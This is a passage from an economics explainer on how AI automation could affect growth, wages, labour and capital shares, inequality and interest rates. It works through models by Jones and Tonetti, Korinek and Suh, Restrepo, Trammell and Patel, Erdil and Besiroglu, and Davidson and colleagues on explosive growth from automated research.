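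Coey also doubts that each task is done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. A nurse or an electrician might use AI for advice while working, so better AI could make them more productive at the task that limits output. If AI doubled what each remaining worker got done, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of workers, and the gain in the cognitive case would again be 48% instead of 19%.

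Jones and Tonetti would divide the nurse's work more finely. In their model, better computers raise productivity in the tasks computers do, but not in tasks people do purely by hand. A machine looks up drug doses, while the nurse turns patients over in bed. The nurse still cares for more patients per shift because the machine has taken over part of the job. On this view, joint work is a form of partial automation. This approach works when the job splits cleanly into parts, and less well when the AI's advice changes how the nurse does the physical work.

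Firms can also reorganise production so that they need less of a scarce task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms group into jobs. Consecutive steps that AI can do without a person form a chain. A firm may gain by giving AI a step that would ordinarily suit a person better, if that step links two automated chains and avoids handing the work to a person and back. A small improvement in AI can then make productivity jump, if AI becomes reliable enough at one more step for the firm to merge several jobs. A model with a fixed list of separate tasks can represent only some of this, as better procedures for existing tasks.

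Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead. Jones says in his slides that weak links are the source of scarcity and earn high returns. This supports Coey's point, because high returns give firms a reason to work on weak links. But inventors have long had a similar incentive to raise productivity in the services that Baumol described, and many of those services have still improved slowly. Coey's objection holds only if AI makes such research more effective as well as more rewarding.

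Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and he expects the limits after about 2030 to resemble energy shortages. σ would still matter in that case, because scarce energy would limit output through the same formula as scarce workers. However, an economy can build power stations much faster than it can raise more workers, so the scarce input would grow faster and the same σ would allow much faster growth.

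Whether human labour stops being the weak link depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's 2030 forecast covers whichever of these tasks growth requires, and he suggests that any exceptions, perhaps dementia care or sports, won't hold back industrial expansion. Factories can grow without more kindergarten teachers, but GDP also includes care and teaching. If people want more of these as they get richer, slow progress there will hold down measured growth even while industry expands very quickly. Factories and data centres also need electricians, so if robots could not do that work, the shortage would slow industrial expansion too.

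## What happens to wages and to labour and capital shares

As long as some essential work needs people, that work becomes more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful. Wages in the models can rise forever, or rise for years and then fall by more than half, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks and how quickly the stock of machines grows.

### Total pay and the labour share

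Total pay can rise even as the labour share falls, because total pay is output multiplied by the labour share. If output rises tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%, total pay rises to about 3.3 times its original level.

| Labour share falls from 60% to | Rise in output that keeps total pay unchanged | Total pay if output rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 times | 6.7 times |
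| 20% | 3 times | 3.3 times |
| 6% | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1% | 60 times | falls by 83% |

If output grows by 10% a year, total pay falls only if the labour share loses more than 9% of its value every year. But total pay can rise while many workers earn less, because the gains may go to workers in jobs that machines cannot yet do. The gains can also come late, as in early nineteenth-century Britain, where wages lagged behind output for decades.

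### Automation versus better machines

Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, distinguish two ways machines advance. Machines can take over new tasks, which raises capital's share of income. They can also get better at tasks they already do, which lowers capital's share when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one.

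The earlier example of an economy with ten equally important tasks shows both effects. It has ten workers and 20 machines, each machine is as productive as a worker, and σ is 0.5. Machines do five of the tasks until an invention lets them do a sixth.

| Tasks done by machines | Number of machines | Output (start = 100) | Labour share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 67% | 100 |
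| 6 | 20 | 110 | 47% | 78 |
| 6 | 26 | 126 | 54% | 101 |
| 6 | 45 | 156 | 67% | 156 |

The invention raises output but cuts wages by 22%, because the ten workers now crowd into four tasks. Adding machines makes labour scarce again. With 26 machines, wages return to their old level, but the labour share is still well below where it began. With 45, the labour share has also recovered, and wages are 56% above their old level. Making each machine more productive has the same effect as adding machines.

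One equation captures both forces over time:

yearly change in capital share = x × labour share − (1 − σ) × g × capital share

As before, x is the automation rate for the tasks people still do, and g is the rate at which machines improve at tasks they already do. When a task moves from people to machines, the income from it shifts from labour to capital, which gives the term with x. When machines improve by 1%, the work they do becomes 1% cheaper, but firms buy only σ% more of it, so spending on it falls by (1 − σ)%. This gives the term with g. The equation assumes that firms automate each task as soon as a machine costs the same as a worker, and that savers supply as many machines as firms want without demanding a higher return.

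The capital share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

capital share = x ÷ [x + (1 − σ) × g]

If automation continues but machines stop improving at their existing tasks, g is zero and the capital share rises towards 100%. If machines keep improving but automation stops, x is zero and the capital share falls towards zero. This is Baumol's cost disease with machines in the fast-growing industry. If both continue at steady rates, the capital share settles between these extremes. This value is stable because a higher share makes the g term larger than the x term, which pulls the share back down.

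Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business had an automation rate of 1.7%, a σ of 0.3 and machines that improved by about 3.6% a year. These estimates imply a long-run capital share of 40%, close to the 42% that capital earned in 2023. The match is not independent evidence, since Jones and Tonetti used the income shares to estimate how fast machines improved, but it shows that the estimates are consistent with each other.

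| Automation rate (x) | Improvement of machines (g) | Long-run capital share | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 3.6% | 40% | 2.4% a year |
| 1.7% | 10.8% | 18% | 2.4% a year |
| 5.1% | 3.6% | 67% | 7.3% a year |
| 5.1% | 10.8% | 40% | 7.3% a year |

Much faster growth therefore need not reduce the labour share. If automation and machine improvement both become three times as fast, wages also grow three times as fast and the labour and capital shares stay the same. The labour share falls if automation speeds up more than machine improvement does, although in this model wages still grow faster than before.

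The assumption about savers matters most in the last two rows. For wages and output to grow by 7.3% a year with constant shares, the capital stock must also grow by 7.3% a year. People would have to save much more of their income, and they might not do so without a higher return.

### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens when capital cannot keep up with automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. In their model, a unit of capital does an automated task just as well as a worker.

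The next table applies their model to the ten workers and 20 machines above, with σ still at 0.5. Nobody adds any machines.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 40% | 22.7 | 1.86 |
| 60% | 29.4 | 1.38 |
| 67% or more | 30.0 | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because machines take over tasks that were holding up production, but later fall because too many workers share too few tasks. If there are two machines per worker, then once machines can do more than two-thirds of the tasks, some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do, and nobody can earn more than it costs to rent a machine. Korinek and Suh show that this threshold depends only on the number of machines per worker, whatever the value of σ. With ten machines per worker, it is ten-elevenths of the tasks.

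A low σ makes wages fall more steeply. In the paper's example with ten machines per worker and σ at 0.2, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Rapid wage growth is therefore not evidence that a collapse is far away.

Saving matters because people build more machines when machines earn a good return. Korinek and Suh call the result a race between automation and capital accumulation. If task complexity has no upper limit, some work always remains for people, and the outcome depends on the automation rate. The values they chose for their simulations give the following results.

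| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | 57% |
| 5% | 10% a year | 29% |
| 9% | 18% a year | tends to zero |
| 12% | 12% a year | tends to zero |
| 15% | 6% a year | tends to zero |
| More than 18% | none, after a fall to the rental cost of a machine | tends to zero |

Up to 9%, faster automation means faster wage growth, since the shortage of workers is what limits output. Beyond 9%, capital limits output, and faster automation spreads it over more tasks than it can serve. The paper says that the labour share tends to one for rates between 9% and 18%. That must be a slip, because wages in this range grow more slowly than output, so labour's share has to shrink towards zero. (The labour share can settle at 57% here even though machines never improve, because machines are already much cheaper than people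 when they take over a task. That saving has the same effect as later improvements.)

The thresholds of 9% and 18% assume that people save 56% of output in the long run, up from about 22% at the start. If they saved 30%, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 5%. An automation rate only three times the historical estimate of 1.7% would then be enough to stop wages growing.

If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated two cases with such a limit, based on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI could be 5 to 20 years away, and two in which some tasks always remain for people.

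| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | grows by about 2% a year | rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | every task within 20 years | growth settles at 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | every task within 5 years | growth takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
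| Bout of automation | a large part of all tasks soon, the rest slowly | not limited by labour at first | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With these parameters, wages fall by 64% in a collapse, from about 1.40 to 0.50. In the last scenario, wages recover because people keep building machines until labour is scarce again.

These results leave out several things that could help or hurt workers. The simulations hold the productivity of machines constant, and if it rose, the wage after the collapse would rise with it. Societies might also reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. Scarce natural resources, however, would hurt workers. When Korinek and Suh give land and minerals a tenth of all income and hold their supply fixed, wages peak after about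 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Capital accumulation slows as minerals run short, while automation continues. The result is this harsh partly because that version of the model assumes minerals are never used more efficiently.

More saving may also help workers less than Korinek and Suh's model suggests, because that model assumes the pace of automation doesn't depend on the capital stock. In *Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu lets firms choose how much to automate, and gives conditions under which more capital lowers wages because it leads firms to automate more. In a version of his model with long-run growth, wages rise as capital accumulates, but a higher saving rate first lowers wages and then slows their growth.

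### When computing can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines the long-run outcome for an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing capacity (compute) keeps growing. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work, where compute controls machines. Some tasks might need so much compute that people keep doing them.

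Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which an economy cannot grow without, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work might include arts and crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. Compute is eventually used for every bottleneck. If only people did one of them, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until using compute became worthwhile.

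After that, people and compute are interchangeable in all essential work. In the simplest case, with one kind of worker and only bottleneck work, output is:

Y = A × (Q + c × H)

Before AGI, output depended on people and machines together, and a shortage of one made the other less useful. After AGI, their contributions add up. A worker does a job that would otherwise take c units of compute, and each unit of compute produces A units of output, so the wage is A × c however much compute the economy has. Output grows at the same rate as compute. With H workers and Q units of compute, the labour share is c × H ÷ (Q + c × H), which tends to zero as compute grows.

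This limit also applies to wages in supplementary work. A hotel might employ people forever, but it would replace them with compute if their wages rose above the cost of doing so. Therapists and athletes may be exceptions. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, so that a tireless AI therapist with perfect knowledge of the patient would win most people over. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this holds for sport, where spectators pay to watch human effort.

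The labour share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, up from 10^15 in 1980, and that a human brain can perform between 10^15 and 10^18. The brains of 4 billion workers would therefore have at least 4,000 times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity kept growing tenfold every seven or eight years, it would match that of the workforce in roughly 27 to 50 years, and the labour share in the formula would not fall to half until then. Better algorithms or faster construction of data centres would shorten that time. The comparison is crude, since AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

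Wages need not stagnate either, if technology keeps improving. In an extension of the model, compute also does scientific research, which raises productivity across the economy. These productivity gains raise wages as well as output, so wages keep growing, though more slowly than output.

The path to this end state depends on whether compute or AI ability is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually, and wages in each occupation move smoothly. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks some abilities, each breakthrough automates a whole task at once. People with skills that AI cannot yet reproduce may earn very high wages until a breakthrough automates their last task, when their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute needed to do their work.

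Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they did before it. He argues that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned more there than outside, the economy would not have been using them efficiently, which competition rules out. He accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land and energy.

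Thompson and colleagues consider the gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In the example with ten workers and 20 machines, the wage is 1.00 both when machines can do nothing and when they can do everything, so full automation leaves workers no worse off than having no machines. But that wage is 46% below the peak of 1.86, which workers earn under partial automation. Restrepo's theorem and Korinek and Suh's wage collapse are therefore compatible, but Korinek and Suh's result is more relevant to people working today because it starts from partial automation.

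Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, although the specialised chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower gains in chip performance, and they report that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. They think Restrepo makes stronger assumptions than unlimited growth requires, because output could grow without limit if AI did only a sufficient set of tasks, even if people kept the rest.

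### Who receives the income from capital

If most income goes to capital, people's living standards depend on how much capital they own. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel revisit this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* and think it was wrong about the past. While capital and labour were complements, the accumulation of capital by the rich lowered its return and raised wages, which limited inequality. If AI makes capital a substitute for labour, accumulation will no longer limit inequality in this way.

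Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If capital earned all income and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

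The true figure could be higher, because richer and poorer people own different kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly ordinary houses, which would gain little from automation. The companies that might gain most are often private, and few people can invest in them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

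Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but objects to Trammell and Patel's inference that a rising share will reach 100%, since it could stop at 60% or 70%. For the share to reach 100%, capital must accumulate without end, so its return must always exceed what savers demand plus what they lose as machines wear out or become obsolete. Rapid progress speeds up obsolescence. For example, a new AI chip makes last year's chip less valuable.

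In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, capital produces half its own value each year, savers demand a 4% return, and 10% of capital wears out annually. Accumulation would stop only if depreciation rose to 46% a year. Some AI hardware might lose value that fast, but buildings and power stations would not. When hardware becomes obsolete because better machines arrive, the new machines also do more for the same money, which offsets part of the loss. Albrecht's objection is stronger where land or energy lowers the return on capital.

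Albrecht also says that labour becomes worthless if capital can replace it perfectly. But in Restrepo's model, a worker who can be replaced by a machine is still worth what the machine costs.

The disagreement extends to taxes. Trammell and Patel see a progressive tax on capital as practically the only way to contain inequality after full automation, though they admit it would slow growth. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers by leaving them with fewer machines. Each argument fits a different stage of automation. In the ten-task economy, having 26 machines instead of 45 cuts wages by about a third. In Restrepo's end state, the wage is A × c however much compute there is, so a tax that slowed the growth of compute would not lower wages unless it also slowed research.

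The owners may also live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as Britain that pays foreign companies for the use of AI. The payments come to about an eighth of output, and foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. The 70% figure depends on many assumptions about saving and returns. Even without those assumptions, a country's output can grow quickly while much of the income goes abroad, and GDP includes all of that income.

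### The US labour share in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' record low of 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026 covers US business outside farming. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country. That share may be below half this year for the first time since 1929. Hourly pay still rose by 0.7% more than consumer prices over the past year, while output per hour rose by 2.4%.

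The models predict a falling labour share when automation outpaces the improvement of machines, but other causes, such as rising markups, would look the same in these figures. If pay makes up 66% of a firm's costs and the firm charges 10% more than its costs, its labour share is 60%. If it raises the markup to 20%, the labour share falls to 55%, although nobody's job has changed. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% over the past year, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. That could reflect higher markups, cheaper production or an ordinary upswing. The statistics combine profit and the return on machines in non-labour income, so they cannot separate these causes.

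Broader measures of the labour share count rents as capital income, including an estimate of the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes. When housing becomes scarcer and rents rise faster than other incomes, the labour share falls. According to Wossnig's summary, the economist Matthew Rognlie found that much of the earlier rise in the capital share came from housing and markups rather than productive capital. The bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied homes, so housing explains less of the record low in the business labour share than of the fall in the national one.

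Self-employment also makes the labour share hard to measure, because the income of a shopkeeper or a farmer comes from both their work and their capital. The bureau estimates the part that comes from work by assuming that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees. If their actual hourly earnings grow faster or more slowly than employees' hourly pay, the measured labour share can move in the wrong direction.

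The measured labour share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from output. Suppose output is 100, pay is 60 and replacing worn-out capital takes 15. Workers then receive 60% of output, or 71% of the 85 that remains after replacement. If firms switch to software and chips that need replacing sooner, depreciation might rise to 20 and pay fall to 57. Labour's share of total output drops by three points, but workers still receive 71% of the remaining 80. Even if automation caused the switch, the owners of capital have not gained at workers' expense.

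Small changes in the labour share between quarters mean very little. The previous record low was 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau has since revised third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, and the accompanying revision to labour costs is enough to move the labour share by nearly 0.2 percentage points.

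The long decline in the labour share needs an explanation, but much of it came before 2012, before the recent progress in AI. Robots and older software may have contributed to that earlier fall. Comparing industries would give better evidence on automation, by showing whether the labour share fell most where machines took over the most work, and whether that pattern remains after allowing for markups.

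## Feedback from machines that build machines and do research

If machines can build more machines, or do the research that improves them, some of their output raises future output. Machines that only copy themselves produce steady growth, which can be surprisingly slow. Growth accelerates if the machines also keep improving, and it can accelerate without outside help if they do the research themselves.

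### Machines that build machines

In the Solow model, growth fades because extra capital has to share a limited number of workers. If machines can do every task, capital no longer needs workers, and twice as many machines produce twice as much:

Y = A × K

A here is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, and economists call this the AK model. Capital still changes by sY − δK, saving minus depreciation, so capital and output both grow at the rate:

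growth = s × A − δ

A rich economy typically has capital worth about 2.5 years of output, so A, the output per unit of capital, is 1/2.5, or 0.4. With 20% saving and 5% depreciation, growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Full automation would therefore barely speed up growth if the cost of machines and the saving rate stayed as they are now. At the same saving and depreciation rates, 30% growth would require an A of 1.75, meaning machines would produce output equal to their own value in about seven months.

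| Capital-output ratio | A | Growth with 20% saving | Growth with 40% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.57 | 1.75 | 30% | 65% |

In a fully automated economy, unlike in the Solow model, more saving raises growth permanently, and people would have good reason to save more because capital would earn a higher return. Capital now earns about a third of income, which at a capital-output ratio of 2.5 is a return of 13% a year, or 8% after depreciation. If it earned all income, the return after depreciation would be 35%. In Korinek and Suh's example, where output per unit of capital (A) is 0.5 and depreciation is 10%, the economy grows by 18% a year only because people save 56% of output; if they saved 20%, it would not grow.

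Growth accelerates if A keeps rising. The next table starts from A = 0.4 with 20% saving and 5% depreciation.

| Yearly improvement in machines | Output growth at first | Years until output grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 145 |
| 3% | 6% | 47 |
| 10% | 13% | 12 |

In Trammell and Korinek's terms, this is a Type I explosion, without a singularity. Cheaper machines have the same effect as better ones. If the price of machines halved, the same saving would buy twice as many, and growth in the first example would rise from 3% to 11%.

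### The price of a digital worker

Whether machines could become that cheap depends on what it costs to replace a person. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work this out for an economy that can invest in digital workers as well as ordinary capital. Digital workers are AI systems that each do one person's work. Labour of both kinds earns 70% of income, and technology does not improve. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if:

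cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They assume that a digital worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing cost about $15,000, cheap enough for 30% growth if people saved 20% of output. But estimates of the brain's computing vary widely. At 10^16 operations a second, the cost would be $150,000, and people would have to save all their output. Hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold fall would take roughly eight years.

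The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every digital worker needed one, each would cost $115,000 and the required saving rate would be 83%. Robots would therefore have to become much cheaper, or each do several people's work. The calculation also assumes that demand doesn't affect the price of chips, but buying hundreds of millions of digital workers would raise it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million of them.

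Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that digital workers would have to make each existing person richer, which might require better products as well as more of them. Doubling the population, by contrast, doubles output by giving twice as many people the same goods. They grant that explosive growth would be much harder if AI did not speed up research, but point out that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

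### Land, energy, materials and regulation

An economy can build more machines but not more land, and there are limits to how fast it can expand mines and power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who say these constraints would limit growth rarely say how much growth would still be possible. That depends on how well machines can substitute for scarce resources.

The next table shows results for the AK economy with A = 1.75 plus a fixed supply of natural resources that initially earns 10% of income. The elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is σ.

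| Number of machines (start = 1) | Output growth, σ = 1 | Output growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 21% | 6% |
| 61 | 16% | 0% |

Growth starts at 27% whether σ is 0.5 or 1. With σ = 0.5, it stops when output reaches 8.7 times its starting level. With σ = 1, it slows gradually, and output is 40 times its starting level when there are 61 times as many machines. Fixed resources may thus do more to limit how rich the economy eventually gets than to prevent some years of very fast growth.

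The supply of most resources can also grow, and its growth rate can limit the growth of output. If output grew by 30% a year and each unit of output needed 2% less energy every year, energy supply would have to grow by 27% a year. If energy supply grew by only 10% a year, and nothing could replace energy, output growth would soon fall to about 12% a year.

The time it takes to build machines also slows growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a delay of a few years between investing in digital workers and having them reduces growth only slightly. The reduction is larger in the AK example. If machines start work an average of two years after the saving that paid for them, growth falls from 30% to about 20%, which is still very fast but below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

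Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, or limit the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules could delay explosive growth but are unlikely to block it, because a country that gave up AI would lose wealth and military power to others. They expect the rules to work like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons but didn't stop it. They also note that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and the government had given up on the bans by the 1840s.

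The English example concerns keeping a technology from foreigners, which is harder than forbidding domestic hospitals to replace nurses with machines. If care is a weak link, a few such rules could hold down measured output considerably. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss such artificial bottlenecks, but their argument relies on the incentive to remove them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even.

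### Interest rates when people expect fast growth

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them more. The usual formula is:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the return people would want even without growth. (This is not the ρ in the constant-elasticity formula.) γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much.

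| Expected growth | Real interest rate, ρ = 1%, γ = 1 | Real interest rate, ρ = 1%, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, capital returns 40% after depreciation. The formula gives the same return when ρ is 4%, γ is 2 and growth is 18% (4% + 2 × 18% = 40%).

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. If investors did expect it, they would sell long-term bonds, and real yields would be far higher. The prospect of human extinction would also raise yields, because people would have less reason to save. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term US yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas news of faster growth should raise them.

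However, bond yields are a poor guide to outcomes that investors think are possible but unlikely. Suppose the real interest rate is normally 3%, and there is some chance that in ten years growth jumps to 30% and the real rate to 31%. If investors are certain of the jump, a 30-year bond yields 21% a year. At a 50% chance it yields 5.4%, and at a 20% chance only 3.8%. The bond is worth almost nothing in the explosive case, so its price mostly reflects the normal one. Yields of 3% or 4% are therefore evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but hardly evidence that they put its chance below 20%.

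Critics also doubt that bond prices reflect the views of investors who foresee explosive growth. These investors can bet against long-term bonds but may lose money for years before being proved right. And if workers fear losing their wages to AI, they may save more, which would lower interest rates even as expected growth rises.

### Why ideas get harder to find

In the AK model, machines get better only if something outside the model improves them. Research is the obvious candidate, and economists describe it with an idea production function:

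growth of A = v × R ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of a technology, R is research effort and v is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast further advances become harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps the technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology means that the next percentage point of growth takes twice as much research. (Some versions also let extra researchers duplicate each other's work, which changes the measured β but not the logic.)

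Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated these effects in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while TFP growth, if anything, slowed.

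These figures imply a β of only about 0.2 for chips, because progress was so fast. Doubling chip performance therefore makes further progress just 15% harder. For the whole economy β is about 3.1, so doubling TFP makes further growth almost nine times as hard. The number of human researchers cannot grow fast enough to offset this forever, so growth in such models eventually depends on population.

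AI could change this if better technology also supplied more researchers. Suppose AI does all research on AI software, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers. Then R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). The growth rate rises if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and falls if β is above 1. In the earlier growth equation, Φ is 2 − β. If AI does only a fraction f of the research tasks, growth accelerates when f is greater than β.

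### When several feedback loops combine

AI research does not improve only software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loops that run through software, hardware, other technology and the production of goods. In their model, growth becomes explosive if:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α) × β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's labour tasks that AI does. The sectors are the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research into all other technology (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in a research field, and α is the share of income that ordinary capital earns. Work that ordinary machines already do counts towards α, so past automation does not by itself satisfy the condition.

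The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour. AI labour depends on software quality, chip quality and the number of chips.

- Software research effort rises by f_S%. Because ideas get harder to find, this eventually improves software by f_S/β_S %.
- In the same way, chips improve by f_H/β_H %.
- Other research raises TFP by f_A/β_A %. Output rises by more than that, because capital builds up along with it, which is why the last term includes 1 − α.
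- AI workers in ordinary production raise output directly, by f_Y % once capital has caught up.

Extra output pays for more chips, and better software and chips make each chip do more work, so the four effects together raise AI labour further. If this further rise is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. If it is less than 1%, the rounds shrink towards zero, though the economy still ends up richer.

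The AK model is the special case in which AI does all ordinary production and no research, so the sum is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. Any automated research raises the sum above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result with a different method. Using Bloom and colleagues' β of about 3.1 and assuming research is paid for out of output, they find that growth accelerates as long as doubling all machines multiplies output by at least 2^0.68, or about 1.6. If σ between resources and machines is 1, fixed land and resources could then earn up to about a third of income without preventing this acceleration.

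### How much automation the condition requires

Davidson and colleagues find that the threshold is low. Setting β to 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology, with α at 0.35, reproduces their results.

| Sector | β | Contribution to the sum if AI does all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | none | 1.0 |
| Software research | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5.0 |
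| Other research | 3.1 | 0.5 |

If AI did everything, the sum would be 7.5, so AI needs to do only 1/7.5 of the tasks in each sector, or about 13%, to bring the sum to 1. If AI automates only software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%. If it automates only hardware research, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If it automates only software research, the sum reaches 1 only when AI does all of that research, which is the boundary between steady and accelerating growth.

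Two-thirds of the total comes from hardware, and so from Moore's law. Paul Luk of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority criticized an earlier draft for this in *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"* (Luk, 2025). If each 1% of extra hardware research eventually improved chips by 2% instead of 5%, the threshold across all sectors would rise from 13% to about 22%, and the threshold for hardware alone would rise from 20% to 50%. There is good reason to doubt that the 5% figure will hold, because Bloom and colleagues' estimate comes from decades when chipmakers kept finding ways to shrink transistors, and that progress may not continue at the same pace.

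A threshold also doesn't show how quickly growth would accelerate. An economy slightly above it would accelerate so slowly that nobody would notice for decades. Luk asks how the result fits with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.7% to TFP in ten years, and with work by William Nordhaus that puts a singularity about a century away. Acemoglu's formula has no feedback, so it can't produce an explosion whatever the inputs. But if AI spread slowly, his ten-year forecast could be right even in an economy above the threshold.

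### The six-year simulation

To estimate timing, Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

With the values above, the sum in this case is 1 from software, 0.25 from hardware research, 0.05 from goods production and about 0.02 from other research, or 1.32 in total. Software alone would only bring the sum to the threshold of 1, so the explosion depends on the 5% automation elsewhere. The result is also sensitive to β for software. If that were 1.5, software would contribute 0.67, the sum would fall just below 1, and the same amount of automation would produce no explosion.

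The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it. The model also describes only the supply side, as Luk notes, and leaves out what people want to buy and why firms would pay for the research. In any path towards a singularity, most of the growth comes in the last year or two, when the delays and shortages that the model omits would matter most. The simulation is better evidence that the loops could produce several years of sharp acceleration than it is for any specific prediction about year six.

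### Uncertainty about β for software

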